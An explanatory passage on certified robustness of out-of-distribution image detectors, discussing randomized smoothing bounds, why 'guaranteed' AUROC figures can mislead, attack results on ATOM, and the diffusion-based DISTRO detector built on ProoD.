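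The noise level was σ = 0.12, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 6.6. A perturbation of length 0.03 can then raise the averaged confidence by at most about 0.2. At a length of 0.14 the limit is above 0.9, which is the whole range between 10% and 100% confidence, so it guarantees nothing. More noise would lower the constant but would also hide more of the image. The averages are estimated from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, so the guarantee takes a lot of computation and has a small chance of being wrong, set at 0.1%.

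The "guaranteed" AUROC is much weaker than its name suggests. An image gets a certificate only if its averaged confidence p is above 50%, and the certificate's radius depends on p, so the attack budget varies between images. For p = 0.6, the radius is 0.03 and the upper limit on confidence is 0.80. Above about p = 0.66, the limit exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative. Images without a certificate get a score of 0, so an OOD image counts as perfectly detected even though nothing has been proved about it. The calculation also uses upper limits for ID images, whereas a true worst case would use their clean or lowered scores.

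A "guaranteed" AUROC can be misleading. ATOM, one of the comparison methods, trains on perturbed outliers and had a "guaranteed" AUROC of 97.2% on CIFAR-10. When Franco and colleagues attacked it by changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, its AUROC was 44.7%. The two tests use different norms, so the results do not contradict each other, but the guaranteed figure does not apply to the second attack.

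Franco and colleagues also built a detector called DISTRO by adding a diffusion model to ProoD. The diffusion model removes noise from each image before the ResNet classifies it. ProoD's small network still provides the certificate for per-pixel changes, and the certified AUROC stayed at about 59.5%, averaged over several OOD datasets. Under attack, AUROC rose from 64.2% to 83.2%. Part of this gain may be due to a weaker attack, because the diffusion model adds randomness that makes the gradients harder to follow.
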